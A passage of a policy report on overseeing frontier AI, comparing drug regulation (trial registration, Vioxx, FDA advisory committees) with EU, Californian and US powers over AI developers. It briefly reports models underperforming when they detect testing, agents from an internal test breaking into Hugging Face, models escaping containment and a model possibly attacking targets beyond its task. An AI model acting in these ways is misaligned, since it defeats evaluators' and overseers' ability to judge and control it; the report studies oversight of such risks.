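For five runs this is about 58%, and for ten it is 82%. The model has not changed, and every published score is genuine.

This can happen without anyone cheating. When a run produces an alarming result of 54, engineers look for a fault in the test and can often find one, but they are less likely to investigate a result of 43.

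Advance registration would remove the gain. Before testing, the developer would specify the checkpoint, the test version, the model's tools and computing budget, the number of runs and the rule for combining them. If it registered one run, a model like this would pass 16% of the time. If it registered five and agreed to report their average, the standard deviation of the result would fall to $5/\sqrt{5} \approx 2.2$, and the extra runs would lower the model's chance of passing to about 1.3%.

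Registration has to come with complete reporting. Otherwise the developer could register five separate tests of one run each and publish only the best. With complete reporting but without registration, the developer could decide afterwards that the first four runs were practice. A draft of the new European drug directive, which the Council of the European Union circulated in February 2026, requires applicants to include all relevant information, favourable or not, with details of abandoned trials.

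Such rules would be harder to enforce on AI developers. Patients, doctors and ethics committees know when a drug trial is under way, whereas a developer can test a model overnight on its own computers and delete the results. To detect this, a regulator would need the logs that record each use of a checkpoint, or an embedded evaluator who could read them. Even with a public register, drug companies and universities often report trial results late or not at all. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) found that only 41% of the trials due to report results on the American register had done so within the legal deadline of one year.

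Neither remedy would reveal a flawed test. If the model detects that it is being tested and underperforms, the scores from all five registered runs will be too low.

### Vioxx

The FDA approved Merck's painkiller Vioxx in 1999. The next year, a large trial compared it with an older painkiller, naproxen. The published article counted 17 heart attacks among patients on Vioxx and 4 among those on naproxen. Merck's data for the FDA included three more heart attacks on Vioxx, and in 2005 the journal's editors publicly criticised the article for omitting them.

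Merck argued that naproxen protected the heart and that Vioxx did not harm it. The trial had no placebo group, so it could not show whether Merck was right. The FDA and Merck did not agree on a new label with a warning until April 2002. In September 2004 Merck withdrew the drug, after a placebo-controlled trial found about twice as many heart attacks, strokes and similar events among those taking it. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and his colleagues later estimated that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. They extrapolated from patients in one health plan, so the true number could lie well outside that range.

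The FDA had a fuller record than the journal's readers but, like the bank examiners at Silicon Valley Bank, did not act quickly on it. This was partly because the law let the agency threaten to withdraw approval once a drug was on sale, but not order a new warning or safety trial. Congress gave it the power to order both in 2007. AI regulators should likewise be able to impose requirements after release, especially when a product's worst effects appear only after millions of people use it.

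### Fees and delays

Drug companies have paid fees towards the FDA's reviews since 1992, and these fees now cover most of the cost. The EMA also gets most of its money from fees. The Council of the European Union's compromise draft, *Regulation laying down Union procedures for the authorisation and supervision* (2026), acknowledges this and stresses the need to protect the agency's impartiality.

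These fees differ from the payments that corrupted the audits in Gujarat, because a company cannot choose its FDA reviewers or take its application to a friendlier agency after a refusal. But Congress has to renew the fees every five years, and the FDA first negotiates terms with the industry, including deadlines for the agency's decisions. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, and two colleagues found in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. FDA staff disputed some of the data. An AI regulator could charge fees without letting companies negotiate over what it does with the money.

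Approval is also slow and expensive. *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026) cites estimates of $30 million to $150 million for a single pivotal trial and more than seven years to bring a drug to market. People who fall ill in those years go without drugs that would have helped them. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that the 1962 law had sharply reduced the number of new drugs without much improving their quality. His critics replied that the number was already falling before the law and also fell in other countries. The size of the loss is still disputed, but an agency that looked only at cases like Vioxx would miss it.

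### One trial instead of two

In February 2026, FDA leaders Vinay Prasad and Martin Makary announced that the agency would normally require one pivotal trial, with supporting evidence, instead of the two it had usually wanted. Congress had allowed this since 1997, according to *One and Done*, a briefing by the law firm Gibson Dunn.

They accept that two trials protect better against chance results. If a drug does nothing, a single trial will wrongly show a benefit about 250 times in 10,000, and two trials will both do so about 6 times. But they argue that the extra protection matters less when companies know a great deal about how a drug acts before testing it, and that reviewers can examine a single trial more thoroughly.

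The argument depends on how many of the drugs that reach a pivotal trial work. If 50 out of 100 drugs work and each trial detects a working drug 90% of the time, a one-trial rule approves, on average, 45 working drugs and 1.25 useless ones, so fewer than 3% of approved drugs are useless. If only 10 work, it approves 9 working drugs and 2.25 useless ones, so a fifth of approved drugs are useless. Requiring two trials would bring that share below 1%, but would reject about one more working drug.

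The rule also makes complete reporting more important. If a company could run five trials of a useless drug and report only the best one, it would succeed about 12% of the time, compared with 2.5% with a single trial.

*Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that former FDA officials raised concerns about how the agency had developed and announced the policy. The FDA was also trying to speed up approvals in other ways. WTTW's *FDA Will Drop Two-Study Requirement for New Drug Approvals* (2026) reports that Makary had already told staff to use AI and offered some companies reviews within a month. Days after the announcement, the FDA issued draft guidance on treatments tailored to individual patients, under what it calls a "plausible mechanism" framework, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *FDA Announces a Single Pivotal Trial as the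 New Default Standard* (2026).

AI regulators should be wary of borrowing this reform. It lets biological evidence partly replace a second trial, but developers understand how their models work much less well than chemists understand many drugs. Repeating an AI test is also far cheaper than repeating a drug trial, so there is less to gain from skipping the repeat.

In July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 letters rejecting drugs that it later approved. Companies had often described such letters selectively to investors. Readers have the same reason for caution when the only account of an outside assessment of an AI model comes from its developer.

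### Would approval work for AI?

In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Carpenter and Carson Ezell define approval regulation as a government licence that depends at least partly on experiments the company must carry out. They conclude that a simple copy of the drug system would fit frontier AI badly, though they think better tests and experience with other AI rules could overcome some of the difficulties.

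One doubt about applying this model to AI is whether a regulator could define the product. A drug sold in a pharmacy contains the same molecule that the trial patients took, whereas an AI product combines a model with classifiers, tools and hidden instructions, any of which the developer may change in any week. The FDA has faced a mild form of this problem with medical devices that use AI. It had approved more than 800 of them by May 2024, according to *Certified Safe* (2024). It can now approve a plan for future changes along with the device, if the maker specifies what it will change and how it will test the result. Such a plan might suit routine updates to an AI model, though it is easier to know what to retest in a device with one job, such as reading chest scans, than in a general-purpose model.

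People use a frontier model for a great many tasks, including some its developer did not plan for. Drugs have unplanned uses too, because American doctors may prescribe an approved drug for conditions that the FDA never assessed. But doctors have at least been trained to judge the risk. Most people who find a new use for an AI model have had no such training, and some of them intend harm.

Drug trials also measure outcomes that specialists have agreed on, such as survival or blood pressure. The patient who bears a drug's risks usually gets its benefits too, but with AI, one person may get the benefit while a stranger suffers the harm, so no trial on willing users would measure both. Carpenter and Ezell add that for some AI harms, nobody can list the possibilities or assign them sensible probabilities. They also note that AI risks may spread, whereas a drug's side effects normally affect only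 the patient, and that several companies may contribute to one AI product. If a second company modifies a model and a third connects it to a power grid, it is hard to say which of them should have applied for approval.

Drug regulation starts well before sale, which weakens the objection that AI can cause harm before release. The FDA can stop a company from giving a new compound to its first volunteer. *Certified Safe*, which argues for approval regulation of frontier AI, proposes one approval before a large training run and another before deployment. At the first approval there would be no model to test, so officials would have to judge the company's forecasts, security and plans. They would also have to decide whether a company's own use of a model counts as deployment. If it didn't, the agents that broke into Hugging Face from an internal test would have done so before the company needed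 the second approval.

Unlike reporting, approval makes a company produce evidence or lose its market. That would be a strong reason to adopt it if regulators knew what evidence to ask for. At present, an AI agency with the FDA's powers would probably have to choose between approving models on tests it did not trust and blocking useful ones because no better tests existed. *Certified Safe* itself sets out steps to take before approval begins. An AI licence looks premature for whole models now, though the case for one may become stronger as testing improves.

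### What regulators could borrow without a licence

Registration, complete reporting and re-analysis do not depend on a power to block sales. Leading medical journal editors showed this in 2005, when they began refusing to publish trials that had not been registered in advance. Between May and October that year, the number of trials on the American register rose by 73%, from 13,153 to 22,714. A law requiring most trials to be registered followed in 2007.

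Nobody in AI controls publication quite as the editors do, since developers publish their own system cards. But large customers, insurers and government buyers could decline to rely on safety scores from unregistered tests, and outside evaluators could require registration in their contracts. The AI Evaluator Forum, whose signatories have already agreed on conditions for embedded work, could run the register. Precise descriptions of dangerous tests would have to stay confidential, but a developer could file them under seal with a date and publish only each test's general purpose and the number of runs.

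In AI, the equivalent of patient records is the full set of test transcripts, including those from abandoned runs. Assessors could re-mark a random sample without knowing the scores the developer's AI judge gave. If several developers supplied transcripts in a common format, assessors could also look for behaviour too rare to stand out at any one company, as the Columbia specialists did with the nine antidepressants. Test transcripts would mostly avoid the privacy problems that user transcripts would raise.

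The EMA's report on its pilot recommends simple standard analyses for every application and deeper ones for contentious cases. An agency with few specialists could begin this way before hiring more. An AI agency could ask for the number of runs and the spread of scores on every major test, then request the transcripts when the published result is close to a safety threshold.

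## Advisory committees and expert panels

A statistician can reanalyze the data from a trial to find out how much a drug helps, but deciding whether that benefit is worth a risk of bleeding in the brain takes judgement, and often a specialist whom the agency has no reason to employ all year. The FDA therefore keeps standing committees of outside experts for fields such as cancer and vaccines. Their meetings also give the public a rare chance to hear a company and its regulator argue about the same data.

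Governments have begun to set up expert bodies for AI too. The European Union appointed 60 scientists in June 2026, and California asked four experts for advice that September.

### How an FDA committee meeting works

A meeting on a new drug usually goes like this:

1. The FDA decides to hold one. It can rule on most drugs without a meeting, though since 2007 it has had to give reasons if it skips one for a drug with a new active ingredient.
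2. It chooses the members, mostly academics and doctors. It can add temporary voters who know the disease. A representative of the industry may join the discussion but not vote.
3. Members report their investments, grants and consulting work. The FDA can exclude someone with a conflict of interest, or grant a waiver if it needs that person's expertise badly enough.
4. The company and the FDA's reviewers normally each write a briefing document, which the agency publishes at least two business days before the meeting.
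5. On the day, both sides present their analysis and take questions. Patients and other members of the public can also speak.
6. The members discuss questions that the FDA has written, then vote at the same moment so that nobody can follow a colleague. Each explains their vote aloud.
7. The FDA makes its decision, which can go against the vote.

The agency controls the questions put to the committee, which gives it considerable influence over the vote. Members can vote differently on the same data depending on whether they are asked "Has the company shown that the drug works?" or "Do the benefits outweigh the risks?"

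Committee members rely on FDA staff to re-analyse the patient records rather than doing it themselves, so by the time the committee meets, the agency has closed much of the information gap with the company.

### How often the FDA follows the vote

In *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions*, Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019) examined 376 meetings between 2008 and 2015 at which committees voted on drugs and other medical products. The FDA departed from the committee's advice 22% of the time. It was stricter than the committee in three-quarters of those cases and more lenient in the rest. Disagreement was more common when the committee itself was split.

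*Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making on Prescription Drugs* (2023) covers only drugs, from 2010 to 2021. Daval and colleagues found that the FDA acted in line with 88% of votes. It approved 97% of the new drugs that committees supported and turned down 67% of those they opposed.

The studies seem to conflict on whether the FDA is stricter or more lenient than its advisers, since in the second it mostly departed from their advice by approving drugs they had opposed. The studies covered different products and decisions, which may explain some of the difference. The length of follow-up may also matter. If the FDA rejects a drug after a favourable vote and approves it three years later, the case will count as agreement in a study with a long follow-up.

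Neither figure measures the committees' influence. The FDA and its advisers may agree because the evidence is clear, and the agency might have made the same decisions alone. Cases where the FDA and its advisers disagree are a better test of influence.

### Aducanumab

In March 2019 the drug company Biogen stopped two large trials of aducanumab, a treatment for Alzheimer's disease, because an interim analysis predicted they would fail. With more complete data, one trial appeared to show that a high dose slowed patients' decline by 22%. The other, which had the same design, showed no benefit.

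Biogen and FDA officials worked closely on the data and produced a joint briefing document for the committee instead of separate ones. An FDA statistician dissented in the document, arguing that the evidence did not support approval. At the meeting in November 2020, the agency asked the committee whether it was reasonable to treat the successful trial as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten members voted no, one was uncertain and nobody voted yes.

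The FDA approved aducanumab in June 2021 on different grounds. The drug clears amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's, and the agency judged that this was reasonably likely to help patients. Officials had told the committee that they were not relying on amyloid in this way, so the members never voted on the argument that led to approval. Three committee members resigned, including Aaron Kesselheim, a Harvard professor who later co-wrote the study by Daval and colleagues.

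A similar drug, lecanemab, later slowed decline modestly in a trial with a clear result. The FDA's reliance on amyloid therefore looks less unreasonable than it did at the time, though the result doesn't show that aducanumab worked.

The committee could not stop the approval, but it had put the case against aducanumab on the public record. Several large hospitals declined to offer the drug. Medicare, the American public health insurer for older people, limited coverage to patients in clinical trials, and Biogen abandoned the drug in 2024. A congressional investigation also criticised how closely the FDA had worked with the company. An agency that ignores its advisers may still face consequences if their advice is public.

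### Members' ties to companies

The best-known dispute over advisers' money concerned Vioxx, the painkiller that Merck withdrew in 2004. In February 2005 a committee voted 17 to 15 that Merck could sell it again. The New York Times then reported that ten of the 32 members had consulted for makers of this type of drug. Those ten had voted 9 to 1 in favour, and without them the result would have been 14 to 8 against. (Merck never brought Vioxx back.)

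That meeting seems to have been unusual. Lurie and colleagues (2006), in *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at FDA Drug Advisory Committee Meetings*, studied meetings from 2001 to 2004. At 73% of them, at least one participant disclosed a conflict. But removing conflicted members' votes would not have changed the outcome of any meeting they could test.

The type of financial tie a committee member has appears to matter more than whether they have one. In *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees*, Genevieve Pham-Kanter (2014) analysed the votes of nearly 1,400 members between 1997 and 2011. Members with a financial interest only in the company whose drug was under review had about 1.5 times the odds of voting for it, compared with members who had no ties. Members who sat on an advisory board for that company alone had about five times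 the odds. For a member who would otherwise be equally likely to vote either way, those ratios correspond to a 60% and an 83% chance of voting in favour. Members with ties to both the company and its competitors showed no such bias.

Disclosure before a meeting also misses later rewards. The journal Science reported in 2018 that, of 107 doctors who had voted on FDA committees, 40 later received more than $10,000 in payments or research support from the makers of drugs they had voted on or from competitors. Of those 40, 26 received more than $100,000. Companies pay prominent specialists for many reasons, so these sums don't prove that anyone traded a vote for money, but a member may well expect such rewards.

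### The FDA's retreat from votes on individual drugs

The committees were already meeting less often before the current administration. Daval and colleagues counted 50 drug meetings in 2012, but 18 in each of 2020 and 2021. In September 2025 George Tidmarsh, then head of the FDA's drug centre, said the agency wanted to move away from panels on individual drugs. He argued that the panels took a lot of work for companies and staff, and that the FDA's new practice of publishing its rejection letters made them largely unnecessary.

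Critics objected that the FDA's rejection letters are a poor substitute for committee meetings. A letter gives the agency's view after the decision, whereas a committee hears both sides beforehand and can change the agency's mind. Publishing rejection letters also would not have revealed the dispute over aducanumab, because the FDA approved the drug.

In 2025 the FDA also held panel discussions on broader subjects, such as antidepressants in pregnancy, and picked the experts for each one. Critics said that most of the speakers on some of these panels held the same view. An official who can choose a new panel for each subject can choose experts who already favor a particular conclusion. This is harder with a standing committee, whose members serve for years.

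### The European Union's scientific panel

The EU's AI Act created a scientific panel to advise the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose models. The Commission appoints the members for two years at a time. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) calls for at least one panel member from each member state, if a suitable candidate applies, and allows no more than three from any country.

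Before the appointments, Zenner (2025) doubted in *Europe’s Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* that every small country had an expert ready for this work. He wanted independent evaluators with direct experience of testing frontier models. The European Commission seems to have found some despite the quotas. Its list of 60 members includes the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, although most members work in universities.

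An FDA committee answers the questions the agency puts to it, but the European panel can start work on its own initiative. Its strongest tool is the qualified alert, a formal warning to the AI Office. The panel can issue one if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the criteria for the Act's stricter rules. It must give its reasons and the relevant facts, and a majority of its members, 31 of the 60, must vote for the alert.

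The panel can also ask for information that a developer has not published. To make a request, the member leading a task, called the rapporteur, needs the support of a third of the panel, or 20 members. The AI Office then decides whether the request is necessary and proportionate. If it agrees, the Commission sends the request to the developer, and the AI Office passes on the reply.

Only the rapporteur and the contributors to the task, normally three people in all, may see the reply. This protects trade secrets but could make it harder to issue an alert. If the evidence were confidential, the 31 members needed for a majority would apparently have to include at least 28 who had not seen it.

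It is unclear how much weight an alert would carry. The Act's preamble says that alerts "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations", according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 163*. The binding text, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 90 Alerts of systemic risks by the scientific panel* (2024), says only that the Commission "may" use its powers to look into the matter.

So far the panel has been most useful in helping the AI Office question developers. It held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 to discuss models that had escaped their developers' control, then contributed to the Office's requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the companies had to say when their models had breached containment, whether this had affected the EU and what they had changed as a result. The Commission's account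 of the panel's meeting on 23 November describes plans for work on cyber risk, biological weapons and loss of control, and mentions no qualified alert.

### California's four experts

On 18 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom ordered two state agencies to recommend changes to California's AI safety laws by 16 November. He asked whether to require outside evaluators at AI companies and how to verify the companies' own safety frameworks, as CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports. Five days later he named four advisers: Jason Goldman, a former White House official, and the academics Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich.

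The 85-page report came out on 18 November. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) says that the state's Government Operations Agency developed the report in consultation with the four experts, while CalMatters attributes the recommendations to the experts. If the agency wrote the report, readers can't assume that all four experts support every recommendation.

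The report recommends compulsory independent testing at every stage of training, development and use. The governor's summary does not specify whether the testers must work inside the companies. Under the recommendations, the state would license auditors and could revoke the licence of one that lacked independence or expertise, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The state would also consider assigning evaluations to auditors itself, much as the researchers in Gujarat assigned auditors to factories.

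The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026) reports that one aim is to keep audits from becoming "regulatory theater". Making audits compulsory could have that effect, though. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that organisations tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only to satisfy the law.

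Nobody has to act on the report. Newsom is about to leave office. His elected successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work with the legislature on incident reporting and shutdown powers, but he did not mention auditors in the statement CalMatters quotes.

| Body | Who appoints it | What it can see | Who must respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA committee | The FDA | Briefings from the company and from officials who hold its data | The FDA must decide on the drug, but need not follow the vote |
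| EU scientific panel | The European Commission | Public material, and company information if the AI Office agrees | Companies must answer the Commission, which may or may not act on an alert |
| California's experts | The governor | No announced access to developers' files | Nobody |

### Experts who depend on developers

Many of the people who understand frontier models best work for the companies that build them. Others used to work there or need the companies' permission to do their research. A panel that excluded all of them would be independent but might not know what to look for.

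The EU bars from its panel anyone who works for an AI developer, or who has a contract with one that could affect their independence. This still leaves difficult cases. Apollo Research signed its agreement to work inside OpenAI five months after Hobbhahn joined the panel. Nothing suggests that he has broken the rule, which is about the expert's own contracts. Members must also publish a declaration of their interests and keep it up to date, and the Commission can keep him off any task that concerns OpenAI. But it would then lose the advice of someone unusually well placed to judge OpenAI's tests.

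Evaluators feel this pressure even when they have no conflict of interest to report on a disclosure form. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a member of the State Assembly who works on AI legislation, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators say they have to be careful if they want to be let back in.

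Pham-Kanter's results suggest that a panel that needs people with industry ties could favour those who have worked with several developers over those who depend on one. The evidence comes from doctors who consulted for drug companies, so it may not transfer to AI. Favouring people with several ties would not help if all the developers wanted the same answer, but for a dispute about a single model, it seems better than treating every tie alike.

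### A panel that sees only public material

Independence would not make up for missing evidence. Suppose that each of 11 members judges a safety claim correctly 70% of the time and that their mistakes are unrelated. The chance that the majority is right is

$$\sum_{k=6}^{11} \binom{11}{k}\,0.7^k\,0.3^{11-k} \approx 0.92.$$

The committee is much more accurate than its individual members because their mistakes tend to cancel out. But suppose that in one case in five the developer's published summary leaves out the decisive test, and everyone who relies on the summary gets the answer wrong. The committee's accuracy then falls to $0.8 \times 0.92$, or about 74%. Adding members could never raise it above 80% unless someone obtained the missing test.

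FDA committees mostly avoid this problem because the agency's reviewers can tell them what the company left out. A panel on AI needs either its own access to the developer's files or help from an agency or evaluator that has seen them and can speak freely about them. An embedded evaluator whose contract prevents it from discussing what it saw would be of limited use to the panel.

A panel without access can still decide what someone else should ask. The EU's question to OpenAI and Anthropic about containment breaches is a good example, because nobody had to know about a particular incident to write it. The Commission asked for every instance, which made it harder for the companies to report only the ones that journalists had already found.

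Panels can also draw attention to disagreements already in public documents. OpenAI's test and AISI's test gave conflicting impressions of whether GPT-6 Astra attacks targets outside its task, and the main results of both are public. At a panel meeting modeled on the FDA's, OpenAI and AISI would each publish its interpretation and answer questions about the other's. The members could then vote on whether the evidence shows that Astra stays within its permissions, and say what further test would change their minds. OpenAI could refuse to run that test, but customers and legislators would know which test it had refused.

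## Legal powers over AI developers and the case for a standing supervisor

A developer can refuse an advisory panel's request to run another test. Since 2 August 2026, however, the European Commission has been able to demand access to a model, run its own tests and fine companies that obstruct them. American states have begun to require published safety policies and incident reports, while the federal government still relies mainly on companies' consent. None of these authorities has a standing right, as bank examiners do, to read a firm's files and question its staff. Some researchers argue that AI developers need a supervisor with that right.

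### What each authority can demand

In early December 2026 the main powers were:

| Type of power | Source | What it provides | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | EU AI Act, Article 91 | Documents and answers about a model | Officials must know what to ask |
| Access | EU AI Act, Article 92 | The model itself, for official tests | Tied to a particular evaluation |
| Outside assessment | EU Code of Practice; Illinois SB 315 | Independent evaluations; annual audits from 2028 | Companies can decline to sign the Code |
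| Reporting | California SB 53; New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Safety policies and incident reports | Small fines |
| Whistleblower protection | California SB 53 | Evidence from employees | Somebody has to come forward |
| Auditor standards | California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Standards and a register for auditors | No duty to hire one |
| Consumer protection | Federal Trade Commission | Documents and sworn testimony | Covers unfair or deceptive conduct |
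| Voluntary access | Agreements with US and UK institutes; White House accord | Whatever the company agrees to | The company can stop |

### The European Commission and its AI Office

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest duties on general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", roughly a risk of serious harm across the EU. The AI Office can increase the pressure on a developer in steps:

1. It can begin with an informal dialogue about the company's tests and safeguards.
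2. The Commission can then request the documents that the Act requires developers to keep, and anything else it needs to assess compliance. The wording is in Springlex's *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information* (2024).
3. If the answers are insufficient, or officials want to investigate a systemic risk, the AI Office can evaluate the model. It can also use independent experts, under the power set out in the European Commission's *Article 92*.
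4. The Commission can require the developer to reduce a risk. In extreme cases it can restrict, withdraw or recall the model, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which adds that the Commission is building secure test environments of its own.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted in July 2026, specifies what access can include. The European Commission can ask for a model's source code, its weights (the numbers produced by training that determine how the model behaves) and the infrastructure that runs it. It can ask for "all levels of access granted to employees", which is more than OpenAI has given its embedded evaluators. It can also make the developer switch off any logging of what the testers do. Otherwise the developer could see the Commission's test questions, which might end up in the training data for its next model.

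These powers are for investigations, though. The access must suit the purpose of a particular evaluation, and the AI Office must first consult a board of member states' representatives. Officials can also interview people and inspect premises, but Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes that power as applying to AI systems, meaning finished products, rather than the models inside them. A developer might well object if an inspector investigating a chatbot asked about an unreleased model.

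The Commission may also struggle to find independent experts. In judging an expert's independence, it must consider any contract with an AI developer over at least the previous 12 months. Apollo Research, METR and Accenture all have such contracts. The rule does not automatically exclude them, but the people with the most experience inside AI developers will be the hardest to appoint.

The Commission first used its powers in late August. It asked leading developers about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of released models. It sent another set of requests to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Mondaq describes the requests as legally binding and dates them to 29 August, but Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first ones to 24 August and notes that they were titled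 "Simple request for information". The title could matter in a dispute, because a company can lawfully ignore a simple request about an AI system. According to Mondaq, a company that ignores a request about a model, or gives a misleading answer, risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover.

Nobody has tested this yet, because the companies replied. On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about models that had escaped from their test environments. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, explained in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. More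 questions can help the Commission learn about unreported cases, but not about incidents that the companies have missed too.

Legal experts also disagree about how far the Act covers these incidents, according to a Euronews report relayed by Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face came from an internal test. The Commission evidently believes it can at least question the developers. If a court ruled that the exemption applied, Europe could use its strong powers only after much of the risk from internal use had passed.

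### Outside assessments and state laws

The Act requires developers of very capable models to evaluate them and try to make them misbehave, and its preamble mentions both internal and independent external testing. That is less definite than Virkkunen's statement to ECO that the Act obliges these companies to have outside experts test their models. The Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act, is firmer. Signatories agree to use qualified independent evaluators unless the model is similar to one already judged safe, or they have searched and found nobody suitable. A company that doesn't sign must show that it complies in some other way.

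Illinois will go further in one respect when SB 315 requires annual outside audits from 2028. Officials could learn from these audits whether a company follows its own procedures, but the audits would be less useful for judging a particular model, since a developer can release several in a year.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act will give developers 72 hours to report. SB 53's definition of a critical incident mostly covers physical injury and catastrophic harm, so the Hugging Face break-in may not have qualified.

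SB 53 also protects employees who warn of catastrophic risks. Whistleblowers can tell officials about things that reporting forms don't cover, such as a test that managers cancelled because they expected a bad result. Mätzler notes that the AI Office also has a whistleblower tool. After OpenAI's dismissals in October, employees may want more certainty about what the law protects before they rely on SB 53 or the tool.

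In September 2026 California passed two laws about AI auditors: SB 813, which sets standards for the organisations that employ evaluators, and AB 1405, which creates a public register. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told Jefferson Public Radio that AI audits could repeat the mistakes of bond ratings before the 2008 crisis, when sellers could shop around for the rating they wanted. Standards would exclude incompetent auditors, but a developer could still choose the most lenient of the competent ones. The state's advisers have since recommended compulsory testing and suggested that California might assign the auditors.

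### Washington's voluntary agreements

OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to give the US government's AI institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, access to major new models before and after release. The UK's AI Security Institute also depends on companies' cooperation. Both institutes have found faults that developers missed, so voluntary access is useful. But a company that expects an unfavorable result can provide the model late or not at all.

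An executive order of 2 June 2026 directed federal agencies to set up a framework under which developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the order rules out compulsory licensing. In September OpenAI, Anthropic and four other technology companies signed an accord at the White House on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight, but it is also voluntary and no court could enforce it.

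The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can compel documents and testimony, but its powers are meant for investigating unfair or deceptive business practices. It opened an inquiry into AI companies in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. In October it subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, reports that each demand ran to 50 pages and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. The FTC could use those files to compare what a company told its customers with what its staff knew, but it would find it harder to act against a dangerous model that the company had described honestly.

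Several bills would give the federal government stronger powers:

- The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), introduced in July, would require model cards, risk frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with heavier duties for larger developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).
- The American AI Security Act, introduced in November, would let the National Security Agency review models for up to 60 days before release.
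- The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

The Kill Switch Act appears not to cover the Hugging Face break-in, although lawmakers introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in that incident. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill covers only systems offered to others and excludes incidents during structured testing. The break-in began in a structured test, with a model that OpenAI had not released.

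Lori Trahan, one of the FRONTIER Act's two main authors, is rewriting it. As introduced, the bill would have stopped states from imposing new risk transparency, audit and incident reporting duties on AI developers. Under an outline Trahan released on 19 November, stricter state laws would survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, relay a Politico report that the new version would also require audits and disclosure when AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement. Trahan's Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, has not agreed to the changes.

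Any bill that Congress doesn't pass by early January will lapse and need reintroducing. The Democrats will then control both houses, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They would still need about 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate to override a presidential veto. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports some bipartisan interest but calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

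### When a fine makes concealment unprofitable

Legal duties to disclose work only if it costs a company more to hide a bad result than to report it. Let $G$ be what the company gains by hiding the result, $F$ the fine and $p$ the chance that the regulator finds out. If the company keeps the gain even when caught, hiding the result is unprofitable only when

$$pF > G.$$

Take a developer with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion. The EU's maximum fine of 3% is €600 million. Suppose that a test result would delay a launch and cost the company €500 million, about nine days' turnover. Then

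$$p > \frac{500}{600} \approx 83\%.$$

Few regulators could expect to discover five out of six hidden results, and that figure assumes the maximum fine. If the company expected to pay half the maximum, hiding the result would be profitable even if the regulator were certain to discover it.

The company might not keep the gain, however. If the Commission withdrew the model and the company lost the whole €500 million as well as paying the fine, the condition would become

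$$p > \frac{G}{F+G} = \frac{500}{1{,}100} \approx 45\%.$$

A power to withdraw a model can therefore deter concealment more than a modestly larger fine would. The Commission has been willing to impose large fines, at least under other laws. In July it fined Google €890 million under its digital markets rules, etailment reports.

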